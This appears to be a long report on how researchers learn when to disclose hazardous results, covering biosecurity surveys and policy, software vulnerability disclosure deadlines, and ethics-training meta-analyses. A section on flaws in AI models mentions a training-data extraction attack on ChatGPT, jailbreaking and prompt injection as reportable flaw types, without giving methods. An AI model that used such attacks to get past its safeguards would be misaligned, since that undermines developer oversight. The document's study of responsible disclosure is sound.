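In a branch of 33 people, 7% is about two people, but the difference between 70% and 7% is still unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. The difference between 71% and 93% might be due to chance, so the figures don't establish that scientists feel more responsible for what they publish than for accidents.

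Participants said how often they considered each risk in their own laboratory, and how often a typical scientist in their research community should. They fell short of their "own standard" if they considered a risk less often than they thought a typical scientist should. Most participants fell short on all three risks. For both misuse and information release, the most common answer among non-faculty (students, postdocs and staff) was that they had never considered the risk.

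This method of judging people is clever because it doesn't require an outsider to decide how much concern is enough. But somebody with unusually harmless work could reasonably think about misuse less often than a typical scientist should. In 71 of 91 answers, participants said that carelessness in their laboratory could cause little or no harm.

Greene and colleagues replied that these judgements may be too optimistic, because most of the people making them had never been taught the subject. Computer models of viruses and studies of how the immune system regulates itself can both raise concerns, since information useful to an attacker need not come from work with a dangerous microbe. In the fourth branch, 17 people said which targets of harm they had ever considered. Most had considered the public, but far fewer had considered crops, livestock or physical materials, all of which appear in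 the US government's definition.

Participants had few chances to learn informally either. Large majorities said their laboratory meetings, where students learn what a laboratory cares about, never or almost never covered misuse or information release. Faculty considered the risks more often than their juniors did, but they seem not to have discussed them much with the rest of the group.

#### When in a project to teach it

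On a five-point scale, participants rated the burden of dealing with information release at 2.39 while designing a study, 2.64 while collecting data and 3.29 while writing and publishing. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the burden were really the same at each stage. The increase makes sense, because a group that thinks ahead can choose another method or find a reviewer, while a group with a finished manuscript may have to give up the paper. A first-year course would reach students when the decision is still fairly easy, though they might have forgotten it by the time they write.

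Most participants also thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risks, and only seven thought the pressures encouraged it. Teaching doesn't remove those pressures, but Greene and colleagues found grounds for using the survey figures in lessons. If most scientists privately feel responsible but rarely hear anyone say so, the figures could show them that their colleagues agree.

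The results come from one university, and only 27 of the responses came from faculty. People who ignored the invitation were probably less interested in these risks than those who replied, so actual engagement may be even lower.

### The training that exists

Most biologists receive compulsory biosafety training. Some institutions add material on dual-use research, meaning work that others might misuse. By 2012 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, was training its own researchers to recognise such work. Yet Bezuidenhout and Morrison (2016), in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, described ethics training for scientists as patchy and without common standards.

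Students can meet the subject earlier through iGEM, an international competition in which teams engineer organisms. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) reports that iGEM began dedicated dual-use workshops in 2021, and that 15 teams identified a dual-use risk in their own projects that year. One of them had attended an iGEM workshop and three had attended similar workshops run by local associations. The other 11 apparently recognised a risk without either. These numbers can't show whether the workshops helped, because they leave out teams that attended and found nothing. They suggest that students can recognise hazards in their own work when a competition expects them to look.

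Established scientists receive more guidance than teaching. Greene and colleagues took their three categories from the WHO's *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* (2022). The framework treats the release of information as a risk separate from accidents and stolen microbes, which gives teachers a reason to cover publication even in laboratories that handle nothing dangerous. Because it is guidance, universities can choose whether to adopt it.

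The Netherlands Biosecurity Office's Dual-Use Quickscan is a shorter tool, a public checklist for a single project. Greene and colleagues liked this approach because scientists could use it on every project and spend more time only on the few that needed it.

Several international programmes try to prepare teachers and early-career researchers. The US National Academies have run institutes in the Middle East, North Africa and South-East Asia that help university staff build responsible science into their courses. The University of Bradford has produced an online teaching resource on biosecurity, described in *Microorganisms* (2016). The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs coordinates the Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship for early-career researchers from the Global South, and some former fellows have gone on to work on national policy.

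Governments have endorsed such efforts in general terms. States that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, have noted the value of training people who have access to dangerous agents or know how to modify them. They also favour voluntary codes of conduct and greater awareness of the treaty, according to a list quoted in *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (2021). A scientist who only models viruses on a computer could easily fall outside a course designed for that group, as did the drug designers who found nerve agents with their software.

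### From reviewing research to refusing to pay for it

The US government adopted its first policy on dual-use research of concern on 29 March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute. Federal agencies had to review the research they funded for work that involved any of 15 microbes and toxins and could produce any of seven effects, such as making a disease easier to transmit. Researchers with such a project had to write a plan to reduce the risk. If the plan was inadequate, the agency could ask them to leave details out of their papers, or it could classify the work or withdraw the money.

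Berns welcomed the policy because it made people think about publication before they had anything to publish. The policy applied only to federally funded research, so a privately funded group could still submit an unreviewed manuscript to a journal. It also didn't cover most foreign research.

A broader policy followed in 2024, covering both dual-use research of concern and pathogens that scientists have made more capable of causing a pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which broadened the definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" (research that makes a biological agent more harmful) and under which new restrictions were due within months. NIH issued notices that May and June on carrying out the order, including one on ending or suspending such research. But Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy, and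 that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

The policy finally appeared on 28 July 2026. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it replaces the 2024 policy and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also adds review and reporting requirements for the life sciences generally and restricts some research abroad.

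Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises the seven outcomes that make research dangerous under the new definition. They include undermining vaccines, increasing transmissibility and altering which hosts an agent can infect, all of which the Fink committee listed in 2004. The committee wanted reviewers to discuss these experiments, whereas the government now refuses to fund those it considers dangerous.

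The change in method may matter as much to researchers as the ban. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules relied largely on a list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. Working out what an experiment might lead to takes more judgement than checking a list, so the new approach should increase the need for teaching.

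It isn't clear that the new federal policy on gain of function research requires any training. Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, a law firm's summary, describes wider duties of review, certification, monitoring, reporting and enforcement for researchers and institutions, but does not list training among them. Universities may well teach the rules anyway, because they could lose federal money, but a compliance course can easily cover which projects to declare without covering what to publish.

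The policy addresses artificial intelligence only lightly. The White House will convene agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including biological research done entirely on computers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The White House has not banned the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. Infectious disease experts have objected to the funding ban itself, telling Infection Control Today that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).

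### Does review find anything?

Rappert collected the available figures on how often reviewers flag biological research for possible misuse, and was struck by how small they were. Between 2005 and 2008 the publisher of *Nature* received 74,000 biological submissions, identified 28 with dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, flagged two grant applications for possible misuse between 2009 and early 2014, and turned both down on scientific grounds. The numbers were this low even though the US government was spending billions of dollars more on biodefence over the same years, much of it on the sort of work likely to raise concern.

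One explanation is that very little research is dangerous. Rappert also blamed the way reviewers work. They look at one paper or proposal at a time, so they can miss risks that build up gradually across many. They seldom know what terrorists want or can do. They also tend to assume that research will bring benefits but demand evidence that it could cause harm, which favours publication from the start. And because few organisations report the results of their reviews, nobody can learn much from experience.

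The 260 scientists who changed their own research suggest that some people may deal with a danger privately, so that it never reaches a reviewer. Rappert acknowledged that the survey wasn't statistically representative, but used it to argue that scientists were more concerned than the official figures implied.

Two teams searched NIH records for dual-use research and flagged very little. One flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress reports. The other flagged 1.6% of 734 registration documents and, on closer reading, found nothing that anybody could readily use to harm the public. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University who favours oversight, told Holtcamp that reviewing such a small fraction could not bring science to a stop. He thought the greater risk to science was an accident with an engineered pathogen, after which the public might demand severe restrictions on all biomedical research.

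Ebright is persuasive about the burden of review, but the numbers aren't evidence that review makes anyone safer, because a committee that missed every danger would report the same low count as one that had none to find.

### Is ignorance the problem?

Marris and colleagues criticised education programmes on different grounds, arguing that many cast scientists as "naive dupes" who hand dangerous knowledge to outsiders without realising it. (One of the three, Filippa Lentzos, later co-wrote the paper about nerve agents and drug-discovery software.) They cited interviews in which British scientists were much more willing to spend time on biosecurity if people treated them as guardians.

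They also thought the programmes taught a misleading picture of the danger. Much laboratory skill is tacit, which means people learn it through practice and working with others, not from papers. Some researchers think a lack of such skill is partly why the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed when it tried to make biological weapons. Professional scientists can also be dangerous. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the Defense Department. A course that warns scientists only about strangers who read journals would exaggerate the danger from those strangers and overlook the danger from other scientists.

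This is a good criticism of what some courses contain, and Marris and colleagues considered education worthwhile as part of a larger strategy. Tacit skill matters less for some results than for others. Repeating an experiment with a virus may take years of practice, but using a finished voice-cloning program after downloading it takes almost none. Machine learning teachers who borrow examples from biology should point this out.

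Defenders of education can answer that ignorance is at least part of the problem. Most of the Swiss scientists worked in fields where people rarely discussed misuse, and the editor who had never heard of dual use was already deciding what to print. The National Academies' survey is harder to interpret. Of the 82 respondents whose research fell into one of the advisory board's seven categories, 30% did not consider it dual-use. They may have missed the hazard, in which case a lecture might help, or they may have understood the categories and disagreed with them, in which case someone would have to persuade them.

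Scientists can also know the rules and still not know what to share, because the rules can conflict. Bezuidenhout and Morrison noted that the Wellcome Trust asked applicants to confirm that they had considered whether others could misuse their results, but also told researchers to share their data with as few restrictions as possible. A biologist following both instructions has the same difficulty that the voice-cloning group has with NeurIPS's code of ethics.

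Greene and colleagues saw a lack of practical guidance for scientists. Their participants largely accepted responsibility for what they released, but few had been taught about it, and laboratories have fewer set procedures for a dangerous result than for an accident. They recommended that training tell scientists exactly what to do when they recognise an unfamiliar risk, including whom to call, and make them feel safe calling.

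## How do security researchers learn when to disclose?

Computer security researchers already have much of the practical guidance that Greene and colleagues wanted for biologists. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can usually look up where to report it and how many days to wait before telling the public. Researchers and software companies argued for years before settling on this routine, and in November 2026 two organisations that follow it announced shorter waits because of AI.

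### Secrecy, full disclosure and the compromise

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break into or misuse a system. The person who finds one usually can't fix it for everyone, because only the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) can send all its users a patch.

The best argument for secrecy is that before a patch exists, most users can do little with the details of a flaw, while an attacker can start using them at once. Supporters of secrecy therefore want the researcher to tell only the vendor and let the vendor decide when to publish.

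Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing everything immediately, argue that attackers may already know about a flaw. If so, secrecy hides it only from users, who could otherwise switch off the affected feature or change products. Publication also pressures vendors that would otherwise delay the repair.

The experience of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, supports part of this reply. Project Zero (2019) explained that its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. Willis (2020) added that the team regularly discovered flaws that attackers had already used.

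Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first but usually sets a date for publication. (Project Zero uses the term only for arrangements in which the vendor sets the date.) This gives the vendor time to write a patch and a reason to do so promptly. But a researcher who keeps to the date will sometimes publish an unpatched flaw.

Project Zero argued that this does little harm because turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skill, and anyone with that skill could usually have found another way in. Patches also tended to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The argument resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning in that it depends on what attackers could do without the publication. It fails if turning a report into an attack becomes easy.

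### How the deadline became routine

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of flaws to vendors since 1988. In 2000 it announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. The same year, a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, a template for individuals who report flaws. It gave vendors five working days to reply. The researcher could allow more time if the vendor stayed in touch, or publish if the vendor ignored the report.

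The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, was published in 2014. It describes how vendors should receive reports and announce fixes, but it doesn't set a disclosure deadline. After it started in 2014, Project Zero popularized the 90-day deadline that many people now know. The team has revised its rule several times.

| Year | Project Zero's rule |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Publish 90 days after the report |
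| 2015 | Allow up to 14 more days if a patch is about to arrive |
| 2020 | Publish at 90 days even if the vendor fixed the flaw earlier |
| 2021 | If the vendor patches in time, publish 30 days after the patch |
| 2025 | Also announce within about a week that a report exists, without describing the flaw |

Willis (2021) explained that the 30 days were to give users time to install the patch. The 2025 announcement, which Willis (2025) described as a trial, names the vendor, the product and the deadline.

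Payment also helped make coordination routine. Many companies run bounty programmes that pay researchers to report flaws privately. Other programmes act as go-betweens. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) describes one that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. It generally gave vendors 120 days before disclosure, but in 2022 it cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws left by a failed patch, because vendors were releasing too many patches that didn't work. Researchers who sell a flaw to such a programme leave the timing to people who make that decision every week.

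### One disclosure from report to publication

On 30 October 2026, Project Zero reported a flaw in part of Apple's macOS operating system. Project Zero's public list shows the product and a deadline of 28 January 2027.

A Project Zero researcher begins by privately sending the vendor a technical description of the flaw and stating the disclosure deadline. The researcher often suggests a patch and can check the one the vendor writes. By default, the team refuses to share the report with other affected organisations because it found that wider sharing could cause leaks and delay the patch.

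Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied on the day of the Apple report, gives example timelines. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team would publish the details on day 77. If the vendor released it on day 83, the team would publish on day 113. A vendor that needed a few more days could ask for the 14-day extension, but the team would still publish by day 120. Without a patch or an extension, the team would publish on day 90.

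If a vendor said it wouldn't fix a flaw, Project Zero published the report with its assessment of the vendor's reasons, which gave vendors an incentive to read reports carefully. If attackers were already using the flaw, the deadline was seven days. By July 2025, the team had made exceptions to its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The exceptions included Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that it kept private for 216 days.

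The team publishes a report by making it public in its online tracker. The entry has a label if the vendor missed the deadline or needed the extension, so a newcomer can see both what the flaw was and how the rule worked in that case.

### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

Project Zero believes that disclosure deadlines make vendors fix flaws faster. Of 2,131 flaws, vendors had fixed 95.5% in time by July 2025, and Project Zero had published the other 95 before users could get a patch. Its researchers remembered much slower fixes in the past, with delays of over six months, but the team had no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline.

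Early figures from Google (2015) show how easily fix rates can make a disclosure policy look more effective than it is. Project Zero reported 73 flaws after 1 October 2014 that vendors had fixed by the following February, 95% of them within 90 days. The count covered less than five months and left out unfixed flaws, so it could have included few slow repairs.

Schoen (2022) looked at a longer period. The table shows the average number of days vendors took to fix flaws that Project Zero reported in 2019 and 2021, with the number of flaws in brackets.

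| Vendor | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 (61) | 64 (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 (46) | 76 (16) |
| Google | 49 (26) | 53 (17) |
| Linux | 32 (12) | 15 (5) |
| All others | 63 (54) | 29 (14) |
| Total | 67 (199) | 52 (63) |

The average didn't fall just because Project Zero reported fewer flaws to slow vendors. If the five groups had received the same shares of reports in 2021 as in 2019, the 2021 average would still have been about 53 days. About two-thirds of this adjusted improvement comes from "all others", a mixture of dozens of vendors. Schoen noted that Project Zero may have chosen different vendors from this group in different years, so the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The basic deadline was also 90 days throughout, so the figures can't show what happened when Project Zero introduced it.

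A deadline might also take effort away from other repairs. Schoen suspected that vendors treated Project Zero's reports more urgently than most, and Project Zero acknowledged that some vendors had put its reports ahead of those without deadlines. Users gain little if a vendor fixes one flaw sooner by delaying the fix for a worse one.

The best evidence comes from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), who used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They estimated that once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Flaws did not become public at random, so those that became public early may differ from the rest. The study also measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication.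 Together with Project Zero's experience, the result makes it likely that deadlines speed up fixes, but it doesn't show that 90 days is better than 60 or 120.

Developers often take longer to release a patch than to write it. Schoen found that, for 75 flaws in three open-source browsers, developers took an average of 8.8 days to post a patch publicly and another 37.3 days to release it to users. Attackers could study the posted patch before users received it.

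### Where newcomers pick up the rule

*Hackers vs. Testers* (Votipka, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 15 hackers and 10 software testers about finding flaws. They learned to do this from their jobs, practice exercises, other people in the field and published reports of earlier flaws. Because the study was about learning to find flaws, it only suggests where people might also learn when to publish them.

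Published reports are probably security research's greatest advantage over machine learning for teaching newcomers when to disclose. In machine learning, a decision to withhold a result usually leaves nothing to read. Security researchers withhold a flaw for a few months and then publish it, often with the dates, so newcomers can study thousands of past decisions. Project Zero hopes its reports will help new researchers join the field. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announced that the company's bounty programme would also publish reports that earn $10,000 or more, starting with those submitted after 1 December 2026. The programme will wait at least 30 days after the fix before publishing.

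Researchers learn more directly from bounty rules, because those who ignore them may not get paid. Under one set of rules on the bounty platform HackerOne, researchers are asked to submit one flaw per report, and only the first person to report a flaw is paid, and only if the company can reproduce it. These rules reward speed and clear writing, but researchers learn less about patience from them, because patience depends on how the company behaves after it receives the report.

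Fear of being sued can also discourage coordination. In 2016 a working group organised by the NTIA, a US government agency, published a survey in which 92% of researchers said they generally coordinated disclosure in some way. Yet 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor. People who care about disclosure were probably more likely to answer, so the 92% may be too high. Teaching students to contact the vendor first won't help much if they expect a legal threat in response.

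University researchers also learn from the conferences where they publish. Many of these conferences refer to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It applies three principles of medical research ethics to computing: respect for persons, beneficence (weighing benefits against harms) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. Security research can hurt people who never agreed to take part, such as the users of a system under study, so under the report's principles, researchers should consider everyone the work could affect.

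A conference can tell researchers how long to wait before publishing, which the report doesn't do. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences, has told authors that notifying vendors will help protect users in nearly every case. It considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication reasonable and expects papers to explain what the authors did about any flaws they found. Since 2025, USENIX Security, another leading conference, has required every paper to discuss ethics. A student who has never taken a course will see these instructions before submitting a first paper, though often after finishing the research.

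### The Linux patches

In 2020 Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and his supervisor, Kangjie Lu, tested whether somebody could slip flaws into open-source software. Using invented names, they emailed a few patches to the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. They designed the patches to look like small repairs but introduce flaws. They said they warned the maintainers before anyone added the patches to Linux.

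The researchers had not consulted the university's review board beforehand, because they didn't think of the study as research on people. After critics objected, they went to the board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research and gave them an exemption letter. The IEEE symposium accepted their paper.

In April 2021 the same research group sent more faulty patches, which it said came from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, responded by refusing contributions from the whole university and starting to remove earlier ones. The university's computer science department suspended the research. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper.

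Linux's Technical Advisory Board organised a review of 435 past contributions from the university. Most were sound, but 39 needed fixing. The board wanted experienced developers at the university to check future patches before the university submitted them. The symposium later set up a research ethics committee to examine papers that worry reviewers.

The case was more about how researchers did a study than when they published it, but it shows the limits of several ways of learning. Wu's mentor was a co-author, so asking him would not have helped. The review board considered whether the maintainers were legally research subjects, while the maintainers were angry that the researchers had wasted their time and experimented on them without permission. The Menlo Report's broader question about who could be affected would have identified that problem. Researchers then learned the lesson quickly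 from public censure, but the censure also punished people at the university who had nothing to do with the study.

### When the flaw is in a model

Some researchers who study how to make AI models fail have adopted the security field's customs. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. The researchers told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. Happe's audit found no mention of notifying the developer before publication in papers that described getting around a model's refusals.

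Reporting a weakness doesn't always lead to a fix. Piao, Woods and Li (2025) recount in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that Boucher and colleagues reported a weakness in several commercial language systems but got little response, and most of the providers had not fixed it at the time.

Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies drawn from lists by the research firm Gartner. Of these companies, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that make models, only 8% had no reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws.

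The study classified 46 of the 264 companies as proactive because they explained how to report AI flaws, and 115 as silent because they accepted reports but did not mention AI. It classified the other 103 as restrictive, mostly because they had no reporting channel at all.

The policies that mention AI are selective about what counts as a flaw. The table shows how many accept or exclude some common kinds.

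| Kind of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model without permission | 9 | 1 |
| Getting a system to act without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but companies seem most willing to hear about threats to their own property and systems. Most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involved harmful content, which the policies often exclude. This exclusion can be sensible, because a bounty programme that paid for every false statement by a chatbot would soon run out of money. Some companies also handle content problems separately. Anthropic, for example, excludes them from its security reporting process but gives researchers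 another address for jailbreaks and safety concerns.

There are also technical reasons why the usual procedure doesn't fit. It requires somebody to be responsible for fixing the flaw, but many models may share the same weakness, and an app's maker may have rented its model from another company. A researcher could report the weakness to the app's maker, the model's maker or all their competitors. If people have downloaded the model's weights, no one can update every copy.

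A flaw in a model may also have no patch, because the model's behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned values rather than a line of code that a programmer can correct. More training or a filter may make the behaviour rarer without removing it. Google warns in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI says in its own that some problems "cannot be fixed directly". Five companies excluded problems that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently, which is a difficult requirement when a model can answer the same question differently each time.

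It is hard to know how long to wait before disclosing a flaw that has no patch. A vendor can test whether a software patch has closed a particular hole, but a filter that stops one version of a request may miss another. Waiting 90 days gives a company time to add safeguards and warn customers, but it doesn't guarantee that the danger has passed, so researchers have to decide what to leave out of the paper even after the deadline.

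The voice-cloning group's problem is harder still, because no vendor is responsible for a fix. The group could copy the practice of warning defenders and setting a disclosure date, but it would have to decide for itself whom to warn and what date to set.

### AI shortens the deadlines

AI is also changing disclosure for ordinary software, because language models have become good at finding flaws. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The team dropped the 30 days it had allowed for users to install a patch. Three days later, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

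| | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |

Both organisations argued that attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. Silvanovich added that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so hiding the details for another month protects nobody. These points weaken the old case for secrecy, but also Project Zero's earlier argument that few attackers could use its reports. If attackers can now use them easily, publishing an unfixed flaw is more dangerous than it was. That gives vendors a reason to work faster, but it is also a reason for caution about publishing on day 30 even if the flaw is unfixed.

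Some evidence suggests that different people now find the same flaws more often. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts that the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher and several Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw private for five days, but other people found and published the same kind of flaw within hours. Google's bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Part of that increase may come from a rise in reports overall, and duplicates from honest researchers don't show how many attackers found the same flaws.

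OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left its deadlines open-ended by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to fix. Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argued that a minor flaw is as likely to be discovered as a serious one, so both should have the same deadline. Anthropic's approach seems better for busy vendors. If attackers are equally likely to find two flaws, the vendor should fix the more harmful one first, and a single deadline can make that harder.

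Vendors made a similar point when Project Zero consulted them. They feared having to fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones, and warned that some companies might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. Project Zero phased in the new limits partly for these reasons. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicted that software maintainers were eventually "just going to burn out and give up".

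By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some reports were only days old, and others had not been independently checked and may have been mistaken. But some serious flaws were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and the company gave their maintainers another 30 days. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic now promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project.

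Project Zero is moving towards a rule that needs less judgement. It used to negotiate with vendors over whether a flaw counted as fixed, sometimes several times for one report, and it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the new policy, it will still record whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but this won't affect the publication date. Newcomers can learn the rule quickly but need longer to learn when to make exceptions. Project Zero expects to keep making them for some hardware flaws, and Anthropic for software that runs critical infrastructure.

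## Does teaching change what researchers do?

Most of the evidence comes from research integrity courses, which cover topics such as honest handling of data, authorship, and experiments on people and animals. People who take these courses usually score better on tests afterwards. There is much less evidence that they behave better, and the main reviews and surveys did not measure whether anyone withheld a result because others might misuse it.

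### Four things a course might change

An evaluator could judge a course for the voice-cloning group in four ways. The evaluator could test whether the group's members learned facts, such as what staged release means. A second test could measure whether they reason better about a case, such as an invented paper whose authors must decide whether to post a model. A year later, the evaluator could use a questionnaire to ask members whether they had considered misuse before uploading their code. The evaluator could also check whether the model is in the group's public repository.

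Success on one measure of training doesn't guarantee success on another. A student can define staged release correctly and still upload everything at a deadline because the supervisor wants the citations. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) reports that people's scores on different ethical abilities tend to correlate only weakly. Questionnaires are also unreliable because a course may teach people which answers sound responsible. A research group's repository is better evidence of what the group did, but it doesn't show why.

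*How do researchers acquire and develop notions of research integrity?* describes the evidence that compulsory American training changes behaviour as "inconsistent and weak", even after two decades. It also cites Resnik's argument that evaluators should judge such programmes by what researchers know about norms and good practice and how they make decisions, rather than by their observed conduct. This is fair to teachers, who can't control researchers' deadlines or supervisors. But a university deciding whether to spend money on a course or an expert adviser needs to know which would do more to change what its researchers publish.

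### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Because the studies use different tests, analysts convert each result into a standardised effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If trained students average 75, untrained students average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5.

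In *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009) combined 26 evaluations of ethics programmes and described the programmes' overall effectiveness as modest. The results varied with course content, teaching method and which outcome the evaluators measured.

Watts and colleagues followed in 2017 with a meta-analysis of 66 studies. Katsarov and colleagues report that the average effect size was 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. Courses shorter than eight hours appeared to work better (0.61) than courses of 16 hours or more (0.39), but Katsarov and colleagues suspected that this comparison was misleading. Evaluators of short courses may often have tested knowledge, which is easy to improve, while those of long courses tested judgement, which develops slowly.

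They therefore analysed each outcome separately. They kept only studies of research integrity courses, which ruled out 36 of the 66 earlier studies, and left out any that merely asked participants how much they thought they had learned. This left 30 studies with 75 effect sizes.

| Outcome | Effect sizes | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 28 | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
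| Judgement about ethical problems | 23 | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.56 |
| Sensitivity (noticing a problem) | 13 | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.64 |
| Attitudes | 6 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.03 |

The figure for behaviour is the highest in the table, but it is weak evidence about conduct. It comes from five effect sizes and 121 people. Katsarov and colleagues also defined behaviour broadly, to include what people planned to do, their moral courage and their confidence that they could act on their judgements. One measure was how carelessly participants filled in a questionnaire. A release course could therefore count as improving a student's behaviour if the student left feeling ready to challenge a supervisor, even if they never did.

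The figures for knowledge and judgement also depend on the test. For one knowledge question, participants had to identify which of several activities does not count as a contribution to a paper. A student can learn that in a few minutes. Scores are much harder to raise on the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and measures how consistently people put principles ahead of self-interest and convention. None of the included studies found a significant effect on these scores, and at least one didn't publish its figures because the result was not significant. Release training may therefore improve decisions about cases like those in the course without improving moral reasoning in general.

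The average for judgement could also be too high because some results were never published. It fell from 0.41 to 0.33 when Katsarov and colleagues corrected for studies that seemed to be missing.

#### How weak designs inflate results

Some evaluators test a class before and after a course without testing a comparison group. Suppose the class average rises from 60 to 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, an apparent effect of 1.0 standard deviations. If students who took no course would have improved from 60 to 66 because they had seen the questions before, the course contributed only 0.4.

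Katsarov and colleagues found signs of this problem. Studies without a control group may have overestimated effects, especially on knowledge, and studies with low response rates tended to report larger gains. But some weaknesses seem to have lowered the reported effects. Studies that accounted for participants' tendency to give socially acceptable answers reported larger effects than those that did not.

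Few evaluations test whether the effects of a course last. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* covers 26 studies of courses for medical students and doctors. Eleven had a control group, five described assigning people at random, and eight tested participants again months or years later. Only one had a control group and tested participants before the course, after it, and again at a later follow-up. Follow-up matters a great deal for release training because a doctoral student might take the course in the first year and not have a hazardous result until the fourth.

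### Which kinds of teaching worked best

The clearest difference was between what Katsarov and colleagues called deliberative courses, in which students analysed concrete cases intellectually, and practical courses, in which they also dealt with the emotions and pressures involved. Practical courses had an average effect of 0.63 on judgement, compared with 0.13 for deliberative ones, and 1.01 on knowledge, compared with 0.48.

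A deliberative class might debate whether a fictional laboratory should publish a voice cloner. In a practical class, a student playing the first author would have to explain to another playing the supervisor, a few hours before the deadline, why the model should stay offline. Courses based on coaching or an interactive novel also counted as practical, and some short courses worked well, including one built around a digital game called *Academical*. Yet in a survey of 99 European integrity teachers, half thought discussing cases was the best approach.

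The results for rules are less encouraging for anyone who wants to teach a release rubric. Students learned more facts when they applied ethical guidelines (0.81) than when teachers covered the guidelines superficially (0.43). But the 16 courses in which students applied guidelines had an average effect on judgement of 0.37, compared with 1.08 for three courses that taught no guidelines.

Three courses are too few to justify abandoning rules, but Katsarov and colleagues offered two plausible explanations. People may resist conclusions they did not reach themselves, and they may stop thinking about a problem once someone gives them the solution. A teacher could allow for both by giving the voice-cloning group its hard case before the rubric.

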